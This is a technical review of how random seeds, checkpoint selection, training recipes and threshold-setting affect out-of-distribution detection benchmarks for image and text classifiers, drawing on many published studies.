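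For text, they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language network, on news articles about world affairs, sport and business, and used science and technology articles as OOD inputs. Accuracy averaged 97.49% across eight seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. The gap in AUROC between the best and worst seeds was 35.68 points for softmax, about 23 for maximum logit and energy, 14.76 for nearest neighbour and 8.27 for Mahalanobis.

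This result does not fit well with the paper's explanation that retraining barely moves the boundaries between classes but destabilizes the density models behind distance-based scores. On BERT, every logit score varied more than every distance-based score, and in MobileNet's split experiment against SVHN, softmax varied more than any other score. Scarce data may still explain part of the pattern. The news collection supplies 30,000 training texts per class, against 5,000 images per class in CIFAR-10, and BERT's feature vector is shorter than the ResNet's, so distances should be easier to model on the news data. That would explain why distance-based scores were stable on text, but not why logit scores were unstable.

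### How typical is a 50-point range?

Other experiments on CIFAR-10 have found much smaller differences. Cheng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 five times and report a nearest-neighbour AUROC of 94.39 ± 0.27, averaged over six OOD datasets including SVHN. Their Mahalanobis score varied by ±1.13. Averaging hides some variation, but even if all the nearest-neighbour variation came from SVHN, the standard deviation there would be 1.6 points, against 14.89 for Szyc and colleagues' deeper ResNet. The ResNet-18 has 512 features, about a quarter as many as the deeper network, and was two points more accurate.

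A more recent paper, *GradPCA* (2025), also found a fairly small difference between seeds. It proposes a detector that uses the network's gradients and tests it on ten seeds of VGG16, an older image classifier, again trained on CIFAR-10. The networks had nearly identical accuracy, and their AUROC varied by no more than about 3 points. This result covers only one detector and one architecture, and 3 points is still more than many published improvements.

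The problem persists at larger scale. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of DenseNet121 on ImageNet-1K, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, with accuracies between 74.25% and 74.46%. On the same OOD images, RankFeat, a detector that removes the largest component from the matrix of features before scoring an image, had an FPR95 of 46.58% with one copy and 84.70% with another. Softmax varied far less, with an FPR95 between 55.68% and 60.97% on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

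Their table is also a reason to compare detectors on the same network. On iNaturalist, the detector of Liang and colleagues, which adjusts the softmax temperature and slightly changes the input, had an FPR95 between 50.56% and 58.13%. This range overlaps with that of plain softmax, so comparing softmax on its best network with the other detector on its worst would reverse their order. When both detectors used the same network, plain softmax did worse on all five networks and all four OOD datasets. The order of RankFeat and energy was less consistent. In a comparison on three networks, RankFeat beat energy on one and lost on the other two.

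FPR95 tends to vary more between training runs than AUROC does. In *The Effect of Optimization Methods on the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Approaches*, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and Salay (2020) trained a small network on handwritten digits five times with Adam, a common training algorithm, and used pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. The softmax score's FPR95 ranged from 7.47% to 16.5%, while its AUROC varied by less than 2 points. They also tried six other training algorithms. The best and worst algorithms differed by 4.2 points in average FPR95, less than half the range across the five Adam runs.

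Some detectors add randomness of their own. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) trains a small extra network on top of the classifier with five different seeds, and reports that the choice of seed affects the results much less than the classifier's initialization does. Rerunning only the detector therefore misses the larger source of variation.

There is little evidence on how much OOD detection varies between pretraining runs of a large network, because few teams can afford to pretrain one repeatedly. *GradPCA* tests a vision transformer on a single public checkpoint, so its results don't show what another pretraining run would have given. Teams can repeat the last stage of training, as in the BERT experiment. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) does this for a related task, using small classifiers that read the internal activations of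 the language model Llama and estimate how uncertain its answers are. Across five seeds, the score of one classifier had a standard deviation of 0.10 when the test task differed from the training task, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Averaging over three datasets halved the standard deviation. Scores varied more between seeds as the test data moved further from the training data, which is the kind of data OOD detectors are meant to catch.

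### What picking the best of ten seeds is worth

Suppose a detector's AUROC across seeds follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and someone trains n networks and reports the best. The expected result is

$$E[\text{best of }n]=\mu+m_n\sigma,\qquad m_n=n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the share of the distribution below z. The factor $m_n$ is 0.85 for three networks, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. With the ResNet standard deviations above, the expected gain in AUROC points is:

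| Detector and OOD data | σ | Best of 3 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, CIFAR-100 | 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Softmax, SVHN | 1.09 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Mahalanobis, SVHN | 6.29 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 9.7 |

The Mahalanobis score averages 78.30%, fifth among the seven detectors, but the best of ten seeds is expected to reach about 88.0%, higher than any other detector's average. Szyc and colleagues reproduce a table from the first version of OpenOOD that lists the best and second-best detector on eight benchmarks. The best detector leads by 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1.5 and 2.5 points. Choosing the best of ten seeds for the Mahalanobis score adds about 9.7 points, nearly four times the largest lead. Even for energy against CIFAR-100, where results vary least between seeds, the gain is larger than three of the eight leads.

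This comparison is somewhat unfair to the benchmark because its figures are averages over several OOD datasets, which should vary less than results on SVHN alone. The normal distribution is also only an approximation. For the nearest-neighbour score, it implies that the best of ten seeds would reach 99.8%, which is hard to believe. On each of the ten trained ResNets, softmax ranked in the top three on SVHN and Mahalanobis ranked fourth or lower. This suggests that bad seeds lowered the Mahalanobis average more than good seeds raised it, so the real gain from picking the best seed was probably below 9.7 points.

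A lucky seed distorts a comparison most when researchers test their new detector on their own network but copy the competing detector's result from an earlier publication. Testing both detectors on the same networks prevents much of this distortion, especially if changing the seed affects both results in similar ways.

### Checkpoints from a single run

A team that trains only once still has to choose an epoch. Szyc and colleagues ran their detectors after every epoch and found that accuracy was almost flat late in training. When the other CIFAR dataset served as OOD data, AUROC was also fairly stable, and the detectors stayed in the same order. With SVHN, AUROC fluctuated strongly for both networks, and the final ranking depended on the epoch at which training stopped.

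Cheng and colleagues found the same late fluctuations with a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet on six OOD datasets, and changing the detection score did not remove them. They also found a slower decline in AUROC that begins earlier. Once training error nears zero, test error can keep falling while AUROC gets worse, so choosing the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy may mean choosing one whose AUROC has already declined.

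To find out why neighbouring checkpoints differ so much, researchers moved the final weights θ by varying distances α in ten random directions d and measured detection at the resulting weights, θ + αd. Small moves changed AUROC and FPR95 sharply. Training also makes small moves of this kind, so stopping one epoch earlier or later may produce a noticeably different detector.

Detection changes more steadily with training in fine-tuned language networks. In *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on four text-classification datasets with three seeds each. They saved checkpoints after 1,000, 3,000, 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 steps. Accuracy levelled off after about 2,000 steps on three datasets and 6,000 on the fourth, and validation loss had not risen by step 20,000. Yet detection got worse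 with longer training for every combination of network and detector except RoBERTa with Mahalanobis.

That exception changed the ranking of the detectors. TRUSTED, the detector the paper proposes, averages features over all layers and measures how central an input is among the training texts. It beat Mahalanobis overall, but on RoBERTa it fell behind after 10,000 steps. Testing only the last RoBERTa checkpoint would therefore have led to recommending Mahalanobis.

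The decline was larger when measured by false-positive rate (here, the share of ID texts flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD texts) than by AUROC. The authors advise early stopping, but the usual trigger, a rise in validation loss, never occurred in these runs. Stopping soon after accuracy levels off would fit their curves better. Their histograms of the scores also change shape from checkpoint to checkpoint, which further suggests that a threshold set on one checkpoint may not suit the next.

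The largest direct comparison of two checkpoint rules comes from Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*. They trained three architectures on 22 versions of their training data with three seeds, and kept two checkpoints from each run: the early one with the best validation accuracy and the last one. They then ran 20 detectors on the resulting 396 classifiers. The early checkpoint was better for almost all detectors, according to a statistical test that compares whole distributions of results. They cite the weakest criterion the test allows, so the finding is stronger evidence of which checkpoint is better than of how large the difference is.

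Most of those classifiers had also learned from wrong labels. Only four of the 22 versions are clean, and the others have between 9% and 40% of their labels wrong. A network that trains long enough on wrong labels starts to memorize them, which lowers its accuracy. The early checkpoint avoids some of this because it was chosen using correctly labelled validation images, so the early rule's advantage may come largely from a better classifier. Only 36 of the 198 training runs used clean labels, and the overall comparison does not separate them, so it is weak evidence about checkpoints of nearly equal accuracy. The paper's plot of maximum-logit scores for networks trained on clothing photographs is more relevant to thresholds. It shows that the typical score and its spread both depend on which checkpoint is kept.

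### When the selection rule decides the comparison

*Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) audits systems that look for intruders in records of computer activity. It trains ten networks of each type and applies three checkpoint rules to the same runs. When the rule keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss on harmless activity, graph neural networks hold a large advantage over simpler linear ones. The averages are much closer when it keeps the final checkpoint or the one with the best test result. One reason is that, for six of the ten linear networks, the loss rule kept the first checkpoint, saved after a single pass through the data. Most of the variation came from individual networks peaking at different epochs, so no single stopping epoch would have suited them all.

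Validation loss can mislead because it measures performance on the training task rather than on detection. *How to pick the best anomaly detector?* (2025) gives an example from particle physics, where a classifier learns to tell real collision data from simulated background so that any difference might reveal a new particle. The loss can also fall because the classifier picks up irrelevant differences within the background. Selecting epochs by a measure that concentrates on the highest-scoring events worked better. For one method, this kept performance above a reference level down to about 600 hidden signal events, whereas selection by loss failed at 900. In the same experiments, when the training data contained no signal, picking the epoch that scored best on labelled test events still gave a detector slightly better than random, an improvement due to the selection alone.

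Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, measured the effect of choosing a checkpoint by its test AUROC. They studied detectors that train only on normal graphs and flag anomalous ones, such as unusual molecules. For each completed run, they compared the last checkpoint with the saved checkpoint that had the highest test AUROC. Across 12 detectors and nine datasets, choosing by test AUROC added 5.12 points (95% confidence interval 3.97 to 6.24). When they instead chose the checkpoint on one half of the labelled test graphs and measured it on the other half, about half of the gain vanished. That part came from choosing and reporting on the same data. The rest came from checkpoints that were better, but finding them required labelled anomalies, which a deployed system would lack.

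The same two detectors led under every checkpoint-selection rule Lu and Yan used, but the order below them changed. Using test labels for selection is also common. The benchmark's shared training code kept the checkpoint with the best test AUROC, although the benchmark's paper does not describe this rule. Of the 14 other code bases Lu and Yan examined, eight used test labels to choose checkpoints or hyperparameters. Nobody seems to have audited code for image OOD detection in the same way, so it is unknown how often published results there rely on a favourable epoch.

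### Averaging the weights

If neighbouring checkpoints scatter around a common centre, a natural remedy is to use the centre. Cheng and colleagues do this by averaging weights within one training run, as follows:

1. Train normally for 100 of the 200 epochs.
2. After each later epoch, update a separate average of the weights, $\bar\theta$, with the current weights θ.
3. Continue training from the current weights, leaving the average out of it.
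4. After the last epoch, use the averaged weights as the network.

With $t_0=100$, the update is

$$\bar\theta_{t+1}=\tau\,\bar\theta_t+(1-\tau)\,\theta_{t+1},\qquad \tau=\frac{t-t_0}{t-t_0+1}$$

With this τ, every epoch counts equally in the average, although the paper calls it an exponential moving average, which would favour recent epochs. If one weight takes the values 0.8, 1.3 and 0.9 in three successive epochs, its average goes from 0.8 to 1.05 to 1.0. The average therefore changes by 0.25 and then 0.05, while the weight itself changes by 0.5 and then 0.4. By the hundredth update, a new checkpoint contributes only 1% of the average.

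The result is a new network that needs its own class means, stored neighbours and threshold. If it has batch normalization layers, which rescale features using statistics collected in training, those statistics usually need to be recomputed too.

Cheng and colleagues plot AUROC during training and find it steadier for the averaged network, although the slow decline remains. To counter the decline they add pruning, which repeatedly deletes the smallest 20% of the weights and retrains the rest. Their table of gains has no row for averaging alone, so its contribution is visible only on top of pruning. The figures are for the softmax score on CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD datasets:

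| Network | Version | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ordinary | 91.63% | 50.00% |
| ResNet-18 | pruned | 92.94% | 46.19% |
| ResNet-18 | pruned and averaged | 93.32% | 45.95% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | ordinary | 91.24% | 46.21% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | pruned | 93.43% | 41.55% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | pruned and averaged | 93.99% | 37.22% |

Averaging lowered FPR95 by 4.3 points on the WideResNet but by only 0.2 on the ResNet-18. The better reason to use it is stability across runs. When Cheng and colleagues also applied pruning and averaging together to two stronger detectors, on two networks and two training datasets, AUROC varied less across five runs in all eight cases, with the largest reduction from ±1.84 to ±0.71. It is again unclear how much of this is due to averaging.

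Averaging needs memory for a second copy of the weights and very little arithmetic after each epoch, whereas the pruning procedure retrains the network in each of nine rounds.

Averaging weights across seeds generally fails because each run arranges its features differently. Fang and colleagues instead pass each image through N networks trained with different seeds, average the logits or features, and compute the detection score from that average. They report better and less variable detection than with single networks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K. The method requires training N networks and running all of them on every input.

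## Selecting the most accurate network across training recipes

Two seeds of one training recipe may differ in accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point, but two recipes can differ by five points or more. Good evidence supports the common assumption that the recipe with the more accurate network also gives the better base for a detector, but only for some comparisons.

### The case for accuracy

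In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) studied OOD detection where every unfamiliar input belongs to a new class. They trained a small convolutional network on some classes of a dataset and used the rest as OOD data. They trained on six classes and held out four for CIFAR-10, and trained on 20 and held out 180 for Tiny ImageNet. Across several datasets and three training methods, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

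That figure covers datasets of very different difficulty. Handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to tell from unseen digits, while Tiny ImageNet is hard in both respects, so some of the correlation would appear even if better training did nothing for detection. The second experiment avoids this problem by testing published ImageNet-1K networks from several architecture families on the same two sets of 1,000 unseen classes. The correlation was 0.88 on the hard set, whose classes resemble the training classes, and 0.63 on the easy set. Among ResNets alone, it was 0.99 and 1.00.

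Vaze and colleagues explain this through calibration, the match between a classifier's probabilities and how often it is right. With unlimited data, cross-entropy training would produce a calibrated classifier, so they expect networks with lower test error to be better calibrated. Low confidence should then be a better sign of a new class. But calibration concerns only images from the known classes, so this last inference is a guess about how the network treats images from other classes.

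There is also an arithmetical reason. AUROC is an average over ID images, some of which the network classifies correctly and some of which it gets wrong. With accuracy a,

$$\text{AUROC}=a\,A_{\text{right}}+(1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

where each A is the AUROC computed with only that group of ID images. Krumpl and colleagues measured both parts on 56 networks. Their averages imply the gains in the last column, provided that a more accurate network leaves both parts unchanged:

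| Score | A, right | A, wrong | AUROC gain per point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.72% | 67.70% | 0.23 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 89.13% | 83.96% | 0.05 |
| GRAM | 89.67% | 89.66% | 0.00 |

A five-point gain in accuracy therefore adds about one point of AUROC for softmax and none for GRAM, which compares correlations between features at several layers with those in the training data. Any larger effect has to come from changes in the features or logits, which can improve or worsen detection.

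### Beyond the baseline recipe

The networks in that ImageNet comparison differ in architecture and size as well as training. Krumpl and colleagues kept architecture and size fixed by using 56 ResNet-50s, each trained on ImageNet with a different recipe. They ran 21 detectors on eight OOD datasets, ranging from photographs of similar objects to handwritten digits and synthetic patterns.

Krumpl and colleagues' baseline, the original recipe, reaches 76.19% accuracy. Up to that level, detection tends to improve with accuracy, with a rank correlation (which compares only the order of the networks) of 0.38. The correlation is −0.082 above that level and 0.04 over all networks. These figures are small partly because they mix results from 21 very different detectors. Averaging over the detectors first, using their table of results, gives a rank correlation of 0.76 for the 30 networks up to and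 including the baseline and −0.58 for the 27 from the baseline upward.

| Recipe | Accuracy | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 77.63% | 89.72% | 40.78% |
| AutoAugment | 77.52% | 89.54% | 40.22% |
| Baseline | 76.19% | 89.07% | 42.05% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 84.13% | 52.89% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 79.65% | 58.89% |
| timm A3 | 77.45% | 79.07% | 72.55% |
| Supervised contrastive | 77.37% | 79.02% | 63.43% |
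| timm A1h | 80.15% | 75.69% | 69.05% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 74.33% | 62.90% |

AutoAugment, MixUp and timm A3 are within 0.1 points of one another in accuracy but more than ten points apart in AUROC. TorchVision 2 gives the most accurate of the 56 networks, but its mean AUROC is no better than that of a network trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to images, which has a mean AUROC of 74.45% and an accuracy of only 56.15%. AugMix and AutoAugment are the only recipes that beat the baseline's AUROC. Each recipe has just one network, so the random seed accounts for part of every gap, but ten-point gaps averaged over 21 detectors are probably too large to be mostly luck.

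MixUp blends two training images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels to match. Both discourage near-certain predictions, even on familiar images. TorchVision 2 uses both and adds label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the correct class. Krumpl and colleagues found that features became more compressed from the baseline through MixUp and CutMix to TorchVision 2. They also found that the maximum logits covered a narrower range, so ID and OOD scores overlapped more.

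The link between accuracy and calibration that Vaze and colleagues rely on also doesn't hold across these recipes. The average gap between predicted probability and accuracy is 3.6 points for the baseline and 41.3 for TorchVision 2. But choosing a well-calibrated network wouldn't solve the problem. The timm D recipe has 79.95% accuracy and a gap of only 3.0 points, but its mean AUROC is 83.47%.

The decline was pronounced for SCALE and ReAct, which rescale or clip the network's activations before scoring. These rules suit the activations of ordinary networks, but the newer training recipes change those activations. GRAM lost an average of 1.74 points relative to the baseline network, and fDBD, which uses distances to the boundaries between classes, lost 2.17. Despite its sensitivity to the training recipe, SCALE had the best average rank over all 56 networks (5.15), followed by GRAM (6.54).

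The particular combination of network and detector affects AUROC more than either does alone. Krumpl and colleagues attributed 34% of the variation in AUROC to the type of OOD data, 21% to the combination of network and detector, 10% to the network alone and 7% to the detector alone.

### Counting misclassified images as inputs to reject

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) change what counts as a correct decision in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*. In their view, a detector exists to protect people from wrong answers, so it should reject every image the classifier gets wrong, including ID images, and accept every image the classifier gets right, including blurred or stylized ones. They set the threshold to accept 95% or 99% of the correctly classified training images, then report the share of test images that the detector wrongly accepts or rejects.

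The choice of which images count as ID can reverse a ranking. When all validation images counted, softmax on a ResNet-50 had an FPR95 27.54 points worse than that of GradNorm, a score based on the size of the network's gradients. When only correctly classified images counted, softmax was 16.55 points better. The threshold explains much of this. A classifier with 76% accuracy gets 240 of every 1,000 ID images wrong, but at the usual 95% setting the detector can reject only 50, so it has to accept at least 190 of the misclassified images. Softmax tends to give these images low scores, so its threshold must be low, and many OOD images are accepted too. The threshold can be higher when the misclassified images are excluded.

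Zhu and colleagues tested nine detectors on 45 classifiers and found that none consistently beat softmax by a wide margin. The rates of wrong decisions below are averages over eight test sets at the 99% setting. The ViM detector combines features and logits.

| Classifier | Softmax | Nearest neighbour | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 31.83% | 72.95% | 68.34% |
| ResNet-50 | 31.59% | 69.22% | 46.66% |
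| SENet154 | 28.71% | 24.79% | 23.81% |
| ViT-B/16 | 24.85% | 24.27% | 23.85% |

They conclude that the classifier is part of the detection method and that researchers should not present a detector as universal after testing it on a few networks. The threshold should be treated as part of the method too. Softmax had the lowest average error of the nine detectors on VGG19, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 at the 99% setting, but only on MobileNetV2 at the 95% setting.

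More accurate classifiers generally had lower error rates in this study, but the measure favours them. A useless detector that accepts every ID image is wrong exactly when the classifier is, so its error on those images falls from 24% to 19% if accuracy rises from 76% to 81%. The measure suits a system that only has to avoid wrong answers, but is less suitable where people need to know whether an image is unfamiliar or merely difficult.

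### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Many networks now train on a large general dataset before being fine-tuned for a specific task. *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024) examines 296 vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Some had trained only on ImageNet-1K. Others had first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset with about 21,000 classes, or with CLIP, which matches images with captions. The OOD data were NINCO, a hand-checked set of photographs that includes classes close to ImageNet's, and synthetic noise patterns that should be easy to reject.

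With the maximum logit, false-positive rates on NINCO fell fairly steadily as accuracy rose, and the relationship was strong for networks trained only on ImageNet-1K (τ = 0.88). With the Mahalanobis score, pretraining mattered much more. The best ImageNet-21k networks had an FPR95 below 30% on NINCO, the lowest in the study, whereas feature-based detectors on CLIP networks commonly had rates above 90%.

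The same Mahalanobis detectors could fail on the synthetic patterns, depending on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. For most ImageNet-21k networks, fine-tuning at a rate of 0.01 gave an FPR95 near zero on these patterns. At 0.03 it was never below 30%. Some of the networks that failed had more than 84% accuracy, while some networks with about 79% accuracy rejected nearly every pattern. Anyone who selected by accuracy and tested only on NINCO would have missed these failures.

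Accuracy was useful for choosing among networks trained with the same recipe. Among those pretrained with larger weight decay and fine-tuned with the smaller learning rate, networks with higher validation accuracy in pretraining tended to have a lower FPR95 on NINCO (τ = −0.72). Müller and Hein recommend choosing the recipe first, then the network with the highest validation accuracy in pretraining.

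Pretraining can also expose a network to classes that a test treats as unfamiliar. The vision transformer that Vaze and colleagues tested did not follow their trend, but it had seen some of the "unseen" classes during pretraining. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k may have a similar advantage on other test sets.

### Do classifiers learn the right features?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of recipe. A classifier learns whatever separates its own classes, and nothing in its training requires it to learn what separates them from everything else. They trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely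 above chance.

To see how much information the features of larger networks contain, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on both ID and OOD features. Even the oracle could not fully separate ImageNet from a difficult OOD set. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong, because a detector with curved boundaries could in principle do better than a linear one. Useful information can also go unused. In a second experiment, restricting the Mahalanobis score to the most informative directions in feature space raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average. But finding those directions required OOD data, and the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

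Logit scores have a different weakness because they measure uncertainty about which label is right, and a familiar image can have several right labels. On ImageNet images that show more than one class, logit scores separated ID from OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Because they want detectors to do different jobs, Li and colleagues regard a low score for such an image as a mistake, while Zhu and colleagues would approve of it whenever the classifier also got the image wrong.

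Their case against the usual remedies is partly logical. Ensembles and Bayesian methods estimate uncertainty about the network's weights, which vanishes as ID data accumulate even though unfamiliar inputs can still appear. Adding an "other" class works only if its training examples resemble the OOD inputs that later arrive. Larger networks help, but slowly, and the oracle's error was still above 5% with a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data.

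The high error rates on *Fi-ImageNet-1k* support the same conclusion, since they persisted even with a network as large as DINOv3-7B. For six of eight models that match images with text, adding a list of words for things outside the ID classes beat the best logit-based detector by 1.4 to 8.7 points. This fits the argument that detectors lack information about what lies outside those classes.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) replies that detectors do fall short of an oracle, but that part of the apparent failure comes from a widely used benchmark that included a training class among its OOD data. Correcting this error raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Krumpl and colleagues' results also count against reading the position paper as showing that supervised detectors cannot work. On the baseline ResNet-50, all 21 detectors separated OOD images from the network's own misclassified ID images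 better than chance. Uncertainty about labels is a poor substitute for a direct measure of whether an input is OOD, but it often carries some of the same information. The position paper shows only that good classification does not guarantee good detection.

### What accuracy is worth in a comparison

A network whose accuracy is well below the norm for its architecture may also be poor at detection. Between networks that share a recipe and differ mainly in size, the more accurate one is a reasonable first choice, especially with a logit score. When networks from different recipes all reach the baseline accuracy, accuracy is a weak guide to detection performance, and it is better to test each network with the detector it will use, on both similar-looking photographs and simple synthetic images. If such testing is impossible and the recipe involves heavy augmentation or regularization, Krumpl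 and colleagues suggest detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbour or GRAM.

A network that is worse at detection may still be the better choice. Compare the baseline ResNet-50 with TorchVision 2, using the accuracies and mean FPR95 values above. Suppose that the detector accepts 95% of ID images, whether or not the classifier gets them right, and that every answer to an OOD image is wrong. Then 1,000 inputs produce this many wrong answers:

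| Share of inputs that are OOD | Baseline | TorchVision 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 236 | 204 |
| 30% | 284 | 316 |

The two networks perform equally well overall when about 18% of inputs are OOD. Below that share, the more accurate network's gain in accuracy outweighs its loss in detection. If answering an OOD input does ten times as much harm as an ordinary misclassification, the share at which they perform equally well drops to about 2%.

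## Keeping the threshold set apart from the data that selected the network

If a team sets the threshold on the same validation set it used to choose the network, the threshold may be too strict for new ID inputs. The chosen checkpoint did best on those validation examples, so it probably suits them slightly better than new ones and may give them unusually high scores. For example, checkpoint A from earlier has ID scores with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. If the validation examples score one point higher on average than new inputs, the threshold at the 5th percentile moves from 6.71 to 7.71, and the detector rejects 12.6% of new ID inputs instead of 5%.

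This mistake shows up only in test results that use a threshold fixed before testing. It does not show up in test AUROC, or in FPR95 when evaluators set the threshold from the test scores.

### Holding back a third of the validation data

Khosla and Gangadharaiah ran such a test on intent classification, where a dialogue system must identify what a user wants and flag requests that match none of its known intents. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on seven datasets with ten seeds each and compared two pipelines. Pipeline 1 uses all the ID validation queries both to tune the classifier and to set the threshold. Pipeline 2 sets aside a random third of those queries for the threshold and tunes the classifier on the rest. Both also use some OOD queries to set the threshold, choosing the value that maximizes the sum of ID accuracy and the share of OOD queries caught.

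They tested the softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores, plus a cosine score, which is the highest cosine similarity between a query's features and those of any validation query. On CLINC, a dataset with 150 intents, the cosine score had a test AUROC of 97.4% in both pipelines, yet its overall F1 rose from 53.8% to 94.1%. (F1 combines the share of a class's queries that the system finds with the share of its assignments to that class that are right. Overall F1 averages this over all the intents and the OOD class.) The other datasets show the same pattern:

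| Dataset | ID validation queries | Energy, F1 in pipelines 1 and 2 | Cosine, F1 in pipelines 1 and 2 | Mahalanobis, F1 in pipelines 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 4,000 | 91.9, 91.3 | 59.2, 95.6 | 86.7, 95.7 |
| CLINC | 3,000 | 93.2, 94.0 | 53.8, 94.1 | 87.9, 94.2 |
| StackOverflow | 2,000 | 87.1, 87.2 | 28.2, 87.9 | 74.7, 87.8 |
| BANK77OOS | 1,506 | 79.5, 79.5 | 7.3, 80.0 | 57.8, 80.1 |
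| BANK | 1,000 | 87.9, 87.2 | 23.7, 88.4 | 37.8, 87.9 |
| OOSBANK | 500 | 83.4, 82.0 | 31.5, 84.2 | 20.7, 84.2 |
| OOSCREDIT | 500 | 80.5, 81.5 | 44.3, 88.4 | 61.1, 88.8 |

(The counts for StackOverflow and BANK appear to include the quarter of the classes that served as OOD data.)

On BANK77OOS, the cosine detector in pipeline 1 rejected almost every test query. Its accuracy was 52.5%, close to the 51.0% that a system would get by rejecting every query, because 2,080 of the 4,080 test queries are OOD. Test AUROC for the two distance-based scores differed by at most 0.4 points between the pipelines.

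For the logit scores, softmax and energy, overall F1 changed by between −1.4 and +1.5 points from pipeline 1 to pipeline 2 across the seven datasets, with an average change of about zero. Khosla and Gangadharaiah's table supports a consistent improvement only for cosine and Mahalanobis, although they write that all the scores improved consistently.

The choice of pipeline also changes which method does better on OOSBANK. ADB, which learns a boundary around each intent and needs no such threshold, had an overall F1 of 81.4%. The Mahalanobis score had an F1 of 84.2% in pipeline 2 but only 20.7% in pipeline 1.

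### Overfitting or self-matching?

Khosla and Gangadharaiah suspect that the classifier slightly overfits the validation queries used to tune it. For the cosine score, a simpler explanation is that threshold examples may be compared with themselves. The score compares a query with the validation queries, and in pipeline 1 the threshold examples are also validation queries. Unless the code excludes the query being scored, that comparison gives a similarity of exactly 1.

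That would explain why the cosine score's validation AUROC in pipeline 1 was 100.0% on all seven datasets. Slight overfitting could hardly produce perfect separation on every dataset while the softmax and energy thresholds still worked. With perfect separation, any threshold between the highest OOD similarity and 1 works equally well on the validation data, so there is no reason to choose one low enough for fresh ID queries to pass. A plain 5th-percentile threshold would be exactly 1 and would reject nearly every fresh query. In pipeline 2, the AUROC on CLINC's held-out queries was 98.1%, close to the 97.4% on test data, so the comparison set there evidently excluded the held-out queries.

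The Mahalanobis score is harder to judge because the paper does not state which data were used to estimate the class means and covariance. It cites as precedents Lee and colleagues, who used the training set, and Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), who in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* used the same ID validation set that they used to select the checkpoint. *How Does Diffusion Influence Pretrained Language Models on Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) uses validation queries for cosine similarity and training means for the Mahalanobis distance.

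Some arithmetic helps here. Let $v_i$ be the difference between example i's features and the mean of its class. If the covariance comes from the same n examples, then

$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}v_jv_j^{\top}\quad\Rightarrow\quad v_i^{\top}\Sigma^{+}v_i\le n$$

where $\Sigma^{+}$ is the inverse, or its substitute when no inverse exists. An example far from its class mean also widens the fitted cloud in its own direction, which limits how distant it can look. In one dimension, if a single example has all the deviation, the variance is $v^2/n$ and the squared distance is exactly n. Fresh examples have no such limit.

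CLINC has 3,000 ID validation queries, so if the fit used all of them, none could score below −3,000. Khosla and Gangadharaiah report that in pipeline 1 no validation query seems to score below −3,000, but many test queries do. This suggests that the fit used the validation queries but doesn't prove it, because −3,000 is also a round number that Khosla and Gangadharaiah probably read off a plot.

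The bias can arise even if the classifier does not overfit. RoBERTa-base has 768 features, so the examples used to fit the score average a squared distance of 768 from their class means. If the features were Gaussian, with 20 validation queries per intent as in CLINC, fresh examples would average about 1,160. This gap should grow as validation data become scarcer, and the losses in the table follow that order. Pipeline 1 lowered the Mahalanobis score's F1 by 6 to 9 points on the two datasets with at least 3,000 ID validation queries, 13 to 22 points on the two with about 1,500, and 28 to 64 points on the three with 750 or fewer.

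Self-matching therefore accounts for nearly all of the collapse in the cosine score, and fitting on the threshold examples probably accounts for most of the collapse in the Mahalanobis score. The stable logit scores suggest that overfitting through model selection contributed little, though a network can overfit its features in ways that barely affect the logits. Rerunning pipeline 1 with each query left out of its own comparison set and its own Gaussian fit would separate the causes, but the paper does not report such a test.

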